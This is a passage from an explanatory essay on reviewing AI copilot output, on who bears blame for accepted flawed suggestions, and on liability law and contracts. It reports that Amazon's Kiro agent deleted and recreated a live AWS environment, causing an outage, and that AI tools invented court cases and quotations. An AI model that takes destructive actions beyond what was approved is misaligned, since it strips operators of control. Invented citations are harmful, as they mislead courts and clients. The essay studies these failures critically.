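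Deliberate friction makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. Designers might ask the reviewer what evidence would change her mind, or make her type the dose instead of clicking on it. Mitchell and colleagues group these measures with having reviewers form their own view first, because all of them require some work at the moment of decision. They concede that people may dislike systems that curb over-reliance.

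A bigger problem is that friction loses its effect with repetition. Claude Code's permission requests were one form of friction, and after 50 of them testers approved nearly everything. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. It attributes the difference to users reading plans carefully and clicking through individual requests, though plans may also give people more to disagree with. Still, a team that can interrupt its reviewers only a few times a day would probably do better to ask them about plans than single commands.

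### Tests, proofs and a second AI

Automated tests avoid the problem of reviewer fatigue, but it matters who writes them. If a copilot misunderstands a payroll rule and then writes both the code and its tests, the tests will repeat the mistake and the wrong code will pass. Bun's tests avoided this because they existed before the translation. A team building a new feature can get some of the same benefit by having a person write the tests from the original request, or at least review them before the copilot writes any code. One developer in the interviews thought that people could ignore the code completely if the tests captured everything the customer wanted, but the silent defects in the coding experiments showed how hard that condition is to meet.

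A machine-checked proof covers every case instead of a sample. Rust's compiler provides one for certain memory faults. It rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it or frees it twice, which is largely why Sumner chose the language. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Bun's Rust code, or 27,000 lines. A person could read those in about 68 hours at 400 lines an hour, although the surrounding code would sometimes need checking too. The proof covers only memory faults, so it did not catch the vanished step in Bun, which was valid Rust.

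A second AI can review code as fast as the first one writes it. Bun's AI reviewers found real faults, and it was sensible to withhold the coding model's reasoning from them, since it might have biased their reviews. But they were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they could miss the same faults it did. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of the faults. A second, equally good reviewer would cut the share missed from 20% to 4% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but it would add nothing if both missed exactly the same faults. Using a model from another company probably helps, but two models can learn the same mistake from similar training data.

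AI review doesn't seem to have solved the shortage of attention so far. In the *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) survey, developers who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and teams with the worst backlogs may have adopted it first. An AI reviewer also produces comments that somebody has to read, and some of them will be wrong.

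### Records of what changed

Records can show whether the other remedies work, although they don't stop errors from getting through. Tsoukalas recommends recording the suggestion and the person's changes. A useful record also shows how long the review took. If the approval rate stays at 97% while the time spent on each review falls by half, the reviewers may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors from time to time and giving a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. Planted errors are a much clearer test than review times, because a fast reviewer may just be good at the job.

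Recording how people work is also a form of surveillance. Once employees know that their manager counts overrides, they can override a few harmless suggestions each day to look attentive. Their reviewing would then look better on record when it had actually got worse. An employer can reduce this risk by using the figures to adjust workloads and keeping them out of performance reviews.

### Two hundred suggestions and four hours

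No remedy gives a team enough time to examine every suggestion closely, so it has to decide which ones to review most carefully. It can spend the most time on suggestions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo. Many developers already do this informally. Those in the interviews reviewed changes to large existing systems strictly but let agents work freely on prototypes.

A hypothetical team receives 200 suggestions a day and has four hours to review them. Twenty are high-stakes, such as changes to payments or passwords, 60 are medium-stakes, and 120 are low-stakes, such as changes to the wording of a help page. In each tier, one in 20 suggestions contains a flaw.

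Under uniform review, each suggestion gets 72 seconds. Under tiered review, each high-stakes suggestion gets eight minutes and each medium one gets one minute. The remaining 20 minutes go to ten randomly chosen low-stakes suggestions, at two minutes each. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of flaws in one minute, 20% in 72 seconds, 30% in two minutes and 75% in eight. The table gives approximate results for 20 working days. All the figures are illustrative.

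| Tier | Flaws in 20 days | Escape under uniform review | Escape under tiered review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Medium | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| Low | 120 | 96 | 117 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 172 |

Tiered review lets more flaws through than spreading the time evenly because, with these catch rates, reviewers find fewer flaws in the later minutes they spend on a suggestion than in the earlier ones. Tiers still make sense because some flaws do far more harm than others. If a high-stakes flaw does 100 times as much harm as a low-stakes one, and a medium-stakes flaw ten times as much, tiered review cuts the total harm roughly in half. A manager who judged the team by the number of customer-reported bugs would wrongly conclude that review had got worse.

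The scheme depends on sorting the suggestions correctly, because nearly all high-stakes flaws that are sorted into the low tier will escape. The sorting doesn't need to be perfect. In this example, it would have to misplace about three-quarters of the high-stakes flaws before tiered review let through more of them than uniform review. But the copilot should not do the sorting alone, because it would then decide which of its own suggestions a person examines. Simple rules are safer, such as putting anything that involves payments, personal data or permanent deletion in the top tier. The daily sample of low-stakes suggestions gives the team a chance to find what the rules have missed.

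A suggestion can move down a tier if its effects are easy to reverse. A wrong price on a website is less serious if an alarm alerts the team to the error and the team can restore the old price within a minute. An email to 10,000 customers belongs in the top tier even if its content is routine, because nobody can recall it.

Automated checks can reduce the number of flaws before people start reviewing. If tests removed half the flaws in every tier, reviewers would miss half as many, provided the remaining flaws were no harder to find. They probably would be harder to find, since tests tend to catch the obvious ones.

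If all 200 suggestions were high-stakes, sorting them would not help. Reviewing each one for eight minutes would take nearly 27 hours a day, and four hours of review would cover only 30. The team would need more reviewers or a copilot that made fewer suggestions.

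## When accepting a flawed suggestion makes the user responsible

Even with tiered review, the hypothetical team lets 172 flawed suggestions through in 20 working days. Someone on the team accepted each of them, usually without reading it. On one view, whoever releases a text or a change adopts it as their own, wherever it came from. A manager who signs a letter that her secretary drafted cannot disown a promise in it by saying that the secretary wrote it. The customer relied on her signature, and would have done the same if a copilot had drafted the letter.

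Adopting a suggestion is a good basis for accountability, because the person who released the work is usually easy to find and can say why it went out. It is a weaker basis for blame, because a manager may have to explain a wrong figure that nobody in her position would have caught.

### Signing for AI-written code

Open-source software projects have turned this view into rules. Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which a named person certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line because only humans can certify this. It also requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* add that submitters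 must understand and be able to defend everything they send. If they can't, the maintainers, who decide what goes into the kernel, may reject the work without a detailed review.

For a while the kernel also asked contributors to name their AI tools in an "Assisted-by" tag. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag because many people left it out, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody was sure what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied on the developers' mailing list that the kernel's other guidelines still asked for disclosure. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, though AI use was probably much wider. The current rules for coding assistants no longer mention the tag. The signature requirement has outlasted it, perhaps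 because maintainers reject unsigned changes, whereas leaving out the tag had very little consequence for contributors.

LLVM, a compiler tools project, requires contributors to read and review all AI output before asking anyone else to, so that a maintainer isn't the first person to read it. Contributors must label substantial AI-generated content and be able to answer questions about it, and each contributor is "always the author and is fully accountable". Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for one bot that maintains certain build files. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted the policy after a rise in nuisance contributions written with AI during 2025.

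These rules are fair largely because most contributors can wait. A volunteer who doesn't understand her own change can hold it back for another week without leaving anyone worse off, but a nurse with a patient dressed and ready to leave can't wait like that. The submitter also shares responsibility with others, even in the kernel, where maintainers who pass a change along add their own signatures to it.

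### From acceptance to blame

A signature alone doesn't show that the person who gave it deserves blame. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. The user could have checked the suggestion and found the flaw.
2. The user should have done so.
3. The user chose to accept the suggestion anyway.

If all three are true, it is fitting to blame the user for the resulting harm. People usually excuse the user by denying one of the three.

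A user who says the flaw was undetectable denies the first premise. This excuse works for a nurse who compared the draft with a chart that was also wrong, and for a programmer who ran sensible tests that didn't reveal the defect. It works less well if only that user was unable to see the flaw. The developer who was new to Go may have been unable to spot some mistakes, but he could have asked a colleague who knew the language.

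Lack of time is a more complicated excuse. Suppose the nurse has an hour to sign 30 notes and needs four minutes to check each one properly. He could check any given note, but he only has time for 15. If the wrong dose is in one of the other 15, it would be unfair to blame him for missing it, unless he chose badly which notes to check or never told anyone that the hour was too short.

When an employer punishes people for refusing a suggestion, their choice to accept it is less free. The recruiting director who felt he had to defend every departure from the software's recommendation still had a choice, but a nurse who would lose his job for delaying a discharge has a much harder one. How far such pressure excuses someone depends on what is at stake. Fear of an awkward meeting may excuse letting a clumsy sentence through, but hardly excuses knowingly letting a double dose through. Whoever set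 the penalty shares the blame for what people do to avoid it.

Finally, the user may have had less reason to check if the provider overstated the product's reliability. If the provider tells the hospital that the copilot always takes doses from the current prescription, and the hospital tells its nurses, a nurse has some reason to spend his time on other parts of the note. An instruction in the terms of use to review everything doesn't remove that reason, because a company cannot fairly invite customers to rely on its product and then blame them for doing so. But a nurse who has already corrected three wrong doses that week can no longer use this excuse.

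### Thirteen hours at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said this was one of at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

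Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the report of a second AWS incident entirely false. Amazon also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

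The two accounts disagree about the second incident but are closer than they seem about the first. In both, Kiro made the changes, and Amazon attributes the incident to somebody having too much access. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the system by hand. But the engineer would have had to think of deleting it, whereas an agent can take that step while carrying out a broader request. Neither account makes clear whether anyone saw and approved the deletion itself. If the engineer approved only the task, it is hard to argue that they adopted everything Kiro did to complete it.

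The company also made choices that the engineer did not. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools had the permissions of a human operator, and AWS did not require a second person to review their changes. Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This shows that Amazon had the power to add the safeguard, though it doesn't prove that leaving it out was careless. Blaming the user was convenient for Amazon both as the engineer's employer and as the seller of Kiro.

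In March 2026, a software error took down Amazon's shopping site and app for nearly six hours. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed such changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a meeting on the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not its cause. It added that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". That is a fairer description than "user error" alone, since it includes the part the company's systems played.

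### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, much of the blame fell on the operators, who had believed a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The control-room indicator light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

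Elish's idea is a useful warning about statements like Amazon's, but it cannot show that blame is misplaced in any particular case. The nurse who signs without reading is the human nearest to the copilot, and he deserves blame. A user is a moral crumple zone only if people blame him despite a good excuse, so somebody still has to examine the excuse. Elish also chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they aren't evidence of how common it is.

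### When nobody seems to be responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. If so, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does, and society must either do without such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

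This argument is weaker for a copilot that waits for acceptance, because a person has control just before the suggestion takes effect. It also assumes that blame requires more foresight than it does. We can blame a dog's owner for letting it loose in a playground even though he can't know which day it will bite. A hospital likewise can know that some drafts will contain an outdated dose, even though it can't know which ones. The remaining gap is harm that occurs although everyone took reasonable care, and people have always had to live with such accidents. The gap could grow as agents do more before anyone reviews their work, unless the people who give them access are held responsible for that decision.

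In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to close the responsibility gap by setting two conditions for human control of a system. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

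The apixaban draft fails the tracking condition because it still gave 10 mg on the eighth day, when all the good reasons supported 5 mg. It meets the tracing condition if the nurse knew that drafts could contain old doses and that he would be accountable for signing them. A hospital could therefore have someone to blame for a system that was not properly controlled.

Tracking leaves unclear whose reasons count. A copilot that produces notes fast enough to empty beds by noon responds very well to the manager's reasons, so it would pass unless "relevant" is defined narrowly enough to exclude them. Tracing, on the other hand, could be too easy for a company to satisfy. The company could train one employee in the system's limits, tell him that he is responsible, and then send him more suggestions than he can read. He would understand his position but could do little about it.

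### A fixed sum of blame?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. If he is right, more blame for a company need not mean less for the user, though companies and users often argue as if it did. Suppose a ward requires two nurses to check a dangerous injection separately, and both sign without looking. Each had a duty to do the whole check and did none of it, so it would be odd to call either nurse only half to blame.

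Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed total. If an injury costs a patient $60,000, she should receive that amount once, and those who pay have to divide it among themselves. Much of the confusion comes from treating blame as a fixed total too.

Someone else's conduct can still reduce a person's blame by giving him an excuse. The manager who insists on 30 notes in an hour makes the nurse less blameworthy because he cannot check them all in that time. Her carelessness about something unrelated that day would not reduce his blame.

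### How people assign blame

People may judge differently from philosophers. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments about a bank's loan team, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. Participants imagined being on the team or read about an employee who was. An investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or assigning the wrong file numbers, but nothing showed which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to themselves or the employee.

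| Experiment | Participants | Whose responsibility | Paired with AI | Paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both parts of experiment 2 | An employee's | About 65 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in both parts of experiment 4 | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
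| 4 | | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In all four experiments, participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a person paired with an AI than to one paired with a human colleague. They also thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, and in the second experiment this statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but a result that appeared in all four experiments is unlikely to be due to chance.

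The result is harder to interpret. The scale treats responsibility as a fixed sum, so "I am more responsible" and "the AI is less responsible" produce the same answer. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible has to move the slider towards the human. In the first experiment, people paired with an AI still put slightly less than half of the responsibility on themselves, and their answers varied more than the other group's, so some of them may well have blamed the AI. The mistake was also imaginary, so taking responsibility for it had no consequences for them. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, so their results don't contradict those of Wiles and colleagues, who compared an AI "employee" with an AI tool.

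Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that someone who gets a good text from a model with little effort deserves little credit for it, but can deserve full blame for releasing a harmful one. In a later experiment with 1,802 people in four countries, *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), participants generally gave users more credit for good output if the model had learned from the users' own earlier writing. The type of model made little difference to how much participants blamed users for harmful output. This difference is reasonable if credit depends on skill and effort, while blame requires only that the user failed to take care.

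Users can be blamed for overruling a copilot as well as for following one. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. The share was about 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and about 50% when the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged the bleed, fewer jurors sided with the patient if they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

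The jurors reasonably treated the ignored warning as evidence of carelessness, but they saw only a case in which the radiologist was wrong. Nobody sues a radiologist for correctly dismissing a false alarm. A doctor who wants to protect herself therefore has a reason to agree with the AI even when her own judgement is better, which weakens her motive to review its output properly. A hospital can help by recording the AI's false alarm rate and the doctor's reasons for disagreeing.

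### Four versions of the discharge note

In each of these versions, the patient keeps taking 10 mg of apixaban after the first week and has a serious bleed.

The careless nurse has ten minutes to spare and can check the chart on the next screen. He knows that drafts sometimes contain old doses, but he signs this one without reading it. All three premises are true of him, so he has no excuse. The provider's model still picks outdated doses, and the provider has as much reason to fix it as if the nurse had caught the mistake.

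The rushed nurse has an hour to check 30 notes. He tells his manager that he cannot check them all, and she orders him to sign them anyway. He starts with the patients he thinks are most at risk and never reaches the apixaban note. He bears some blame because he could have refused to sign the unread notes, although refusing would have kept up to 15 people in hospital. The manager bears far more blame because she knew that nobody would check half the notes.

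In the hidden-flaw version, the nurse compares the draft with the chart, changes the dose to 5 mg and signs. A software fault then sends the original 10 mg draft to the pharmacy. He never accepted that dose, so he can't have adopted it. Whether the hospital or the provider is to blame depends on whether reasonable testing would have found the fault. If it wouldn't have, perhaps nobody is to blame, and Matthias's responsibility gap remains only in cases like this.

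In the known-defect version, the provider learned six weeks ago that its model tends to choose the older of two doses. It has told nobody, and it still assures hospitals that doses come from the current prescription. The nurse relies on that assurance and checks everything except the dose. The provider is plainly to blame, and the nurse much less so, although the nurse should still have checked a dose that could cause a bleed.

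The table shows what each party owes after the bleed, leaving aside who must legally pay for it.

| Version | Nurse | Hospital | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless nurse | An honest admission, an apology and a change in how he works | An explanation to the patient, and a check of his other notes | A correction to the model |
| Rushed nurse | An account of which notes he left unread | An apology, and more time or fewer notes per nurse | A correction, and realistic advice on how long review takes |
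| Hidden flaw | A record of what he checked and changed | A search for other affected patients, and a test of the link to the pharmacy | An urgent repair, and a warning to every other hospital |
| Known defect | An account of what he relied on | A halt to drafting doses until the provider has fixed the defect | An admission of what it knew and when, an apology, and an immediate warning |

The last row would change if the provider had warned the hospital but a manager had left the message unread. Most of the blame would then belong to the hospital, which could have switched off dose drafting the day the warning arrived. If the manager had passed the warning on and the nurse had still signed without looking, this nurse would be more at fault than the careless nurse, because he would have known exactly which line to check.

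## Who pays under liability law, professional rules and contracts

Several people can share the blame for the apixaban bleed, but the nurse will rarely be the one who pays the patient's $60,000. In most legal systems an employer pays for harm that its staff carelessly cause at work, so the patient claims against the hospital and the hospital's insurer pays her. The insurer may then try to recover some of the money from the copilot's provider, but the provider's contract with the hospital probably limits how much the provider owes.

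Other users have less financial protection. A lawyer who practises alone has no employer to pay for her mistakes, though she probably has insurance. Someone who gives an AI agent access to his bank account may have neither an employer nor insurance to cover his losses.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have dealt with accepted AI suggestions most often when lawyers cited cases that do not exist. The leading American example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's suit against an airline over an injured knee. One of the passenger's lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had also invented. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How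 to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

The phrase "existing law" comes from Rule 11 of the US federal courts. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal arguments are based on existing law or make a serious case for changing it. The rule applies whatever tool she uses, because she is certifying her own inquiry. She would break the same rule by copying a fake citation from a colleague's memo. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

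A rule limited to chatbots would also miss many of the errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that the tools involved included Grammarly, which many people use only to correct their writing.

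England's High Court reached the same position in June 2025 in *Ayinde*, which joined two cases. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases against a London council. She denied using AI. The judges concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases, and that either would be serious enough for contempt proceedings. They chose not to start any, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. In the second, 18 of the 45 cases that a solicitor cited against a Qatari bank did not exist. He had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The solicitor was still responsible, because clients pay lawyers to know the law.

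Such cases are now common. By November 2026, researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material held over 2,000 from around the world, Hicks reports. Most involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and usually no insurer. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only court decisions about AI-generated content, not all fake citations, so it can't show how often lawyers file them. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 affected cases in those courts' published judgments of 2026. A barrister's tracker for the whole UK, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), had reached 100 by October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

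Looking up each citation does not catch every error. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, which Delaware's Court of Chancery decided in November 2026, a lawyer cited real cases with fabricated quotations. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes how the lawyer, once he learned of this, filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on a lawyer whose filing contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT, which a search of case law would not have exposed.

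### What firms and supervisors owe

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect clients' secrets, correct false statements to a court and charge reasonable fees. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing the tool may charge for that time and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved her. Because she can bill for review, lack of pay is not a reason to skip it. Under the opinion, managers should also set clear policies, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. The opinion is advisory and isn't binding unless a state's court or regulator adopts it.

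Firms can share the penalty too. Under federal Rule 11, a firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. In *Ayinde*, the judges called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had. In May, LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reported that the large firm Pinsent Masons had referred itself to the solicitors' regulator over a case involving three of its solicitors.

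A firm that has AI rules and training may avoid sanctions even when one of its lawyers is sanctioned. The lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had written rules on AI and trained over 200 of its staff. According to Brinsa, the judge did not sanction the firm but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. That seems fair, because he knew the risks better than most. But the rules and training are not evidence that anyone at the firm read the cases cited in a brief before it was filed.

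Courts make some allowance for lawyers who have little time to check a filing and who take responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. One of them had received the filing at the last minute. He still had a duty to check it, but he took responsibility for the errors and escaped the $3,000 sanctions.

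The penalties can be much heavier. An English tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations while defending himself in a disciplinary case, according to Rose (2026) in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*. Dino (2026) adds in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* that the tribunal cited his repeated failure to verify the material.

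These penalties are not meant to compensate the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 over false citations, and that the money went to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. A client who loses a good claim this way has to sue her own lawyer for negligence and hope that his insurance covers it.

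### Employers and the Air Canada chatbot

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its staff's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. The patient has to show only that the nurse was careless in the course of his job and that this harmed her. If the hospital gave him 30 notes to check in an hour, she can also claim that the hospital itself was careless. The vicarious liability claim is usually simpler because she needs no evidence about staffing. It may fail if the person who signed was an independent contractor, as many doctors in American hospitals are.

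Vicarious liability is hard to apply where no employee accepted an AI's suggestion. In November 2022, a chatbot that answered customers directly on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from the chatbot.

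In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The tribunal member understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

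The ruling came from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no other court, so *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) goes too far in treating the case as the end of the "the AI did it" defence. The reasoning is still persuasive, because a company that lets a copilot answer customers without review has adopted its answers in advance, and customers are even less likely than employees to spot an error.

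California adopted a similar idea in AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore applies to both the provider and the hospital, but it doesn't make either automatically liable. The patient must still prove her case, and the defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that someone else was more at fault.

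### When the provider has to pay

Claims against providers have faced doubt about whether software is a product. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that the EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, will end that doubt in the EU by treating software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

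ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that develops an AI agent or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer and is liable without fault. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires, given its foreseeable uses.

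In the apixaban case, the provider would probably reply that its copilot is only a drafting aid and that the screen tells nurses to check every dose. The patient could answer that the provider knows busy nurses sometimes don't, so using drafts unread is foreseeable. The experiments on automation bias would support her argument. No court has yet decided such a case under the directive, and a judge might accept the provider's argument if the warning was specific and the hospital had ignored it.

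The patient's claim is easier to prove than under the old rules. If she can make it plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused her injury, if technical complexity would make this excessively hard to prove and she has shown that it is likely. The provider can try to rebut each presumption. These rules matter for copilots because the provider usually holds the records that would show whether a model tends to choose the older of two doses.

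The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work and data used professionally. The patient could therefore claim for her bleed and the wages she lost because of it. A law firm whose agent deleted its client files could not claim, because companies cannot bring claims under the directive.

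Losing money without any injury or damage, which lawyers call pure economic loss, does not count either. If a copilot drafts a limit on damages that turns out to be void and the client loses $60,000, she has no claim against the provider under the directive. One reason is that such losses can spread without a clear limit. A fault in a popular tax copilot could cost a million users small sums, and their lenders and business partners could then lose money too. Legislators have generally left those risks to contracts and national negligence law. That is reasonable for two companies with lawyers, but much less so for a consumer who clicked "I agree" to the provider's terms.

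An injured person's own carelessness can reduce or remove her award. Someone who asks a health copilot for her own dose and ignores a clear warning may recover only part of her loss. The nurse's carelessness does not reduce the patient's award, because the directive does not let the provider pay her less when a third party also contributed to her injury. The provider may be able to recover a share from the hospital afterwards under national law, but it cannot use a contract term to avoid paying the patient. The duty to review every draft, which providers write into their terms, therefore protects them much less against claims by patients than against claims by hospitals.

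### The dispute over further rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims fall outside product liability. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to prove that the fault had led to a harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

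The withdrawal came up again in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 and split the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers AI testing and development. She said people call an exploding phone charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

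The new product liability rules already treat a copilot much like a charger if it injures someone, so Van Sparrentak's charger is a weak example. The dispute is about harm those rules leave out, such as lost money and discrimination. Kokalari's answer is not much better. The AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them, but a fine does not compensate a rejected job applicant or a customer who has lost her savings. Even the centre-right is divided. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those pointing to gaps in the law.

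In the United States, Congress is considering a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill is not law and has one Republican backer. Its wording suits an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than an AI-written draft that a nurse signs. If "third parties" excludes the user, the bill may also do little for people who lose money through their own agents.

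### What copilot contracts promise

Contracts decide most disputes between providers and their customers. The table compares three sets of standard terms. Providers revise these terms often, so the date of each version matters, and large customers can negotiate their own.

| Terms | Who must check the output | Most the provider will normally pay | If someone sues over copyright in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
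| ChatGPT for individuals (December 2024) | The user | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more | OpenAI makes no promise to defend the user |
| Claude for businesses (June 2025) | The business | The last 12 months' fees | Anthropic defends the business, with exceptions such as output it has modified |
| GitHub Copilot for businesses (Microsoft's copyright commitment of 2023) | The user | The last 12 months' fees | Microsoft defends the business if it has switched on a filter for code that matches public code |

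All three make the customer responsible for checking, and limit what the provider owes if the customer misses an error. The caps are small compared with the harm a copilot can do. A lawyer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from the provider, even if a faulty clause cost her client $60,000. A hospital that pays $30 a month for each of 500 nurses could recover at most $180,000, enough to cover three such bleeds. But the cap limits only what the customer can claim, so the patient, who never agreed to it, can sue the provider for the full amount.

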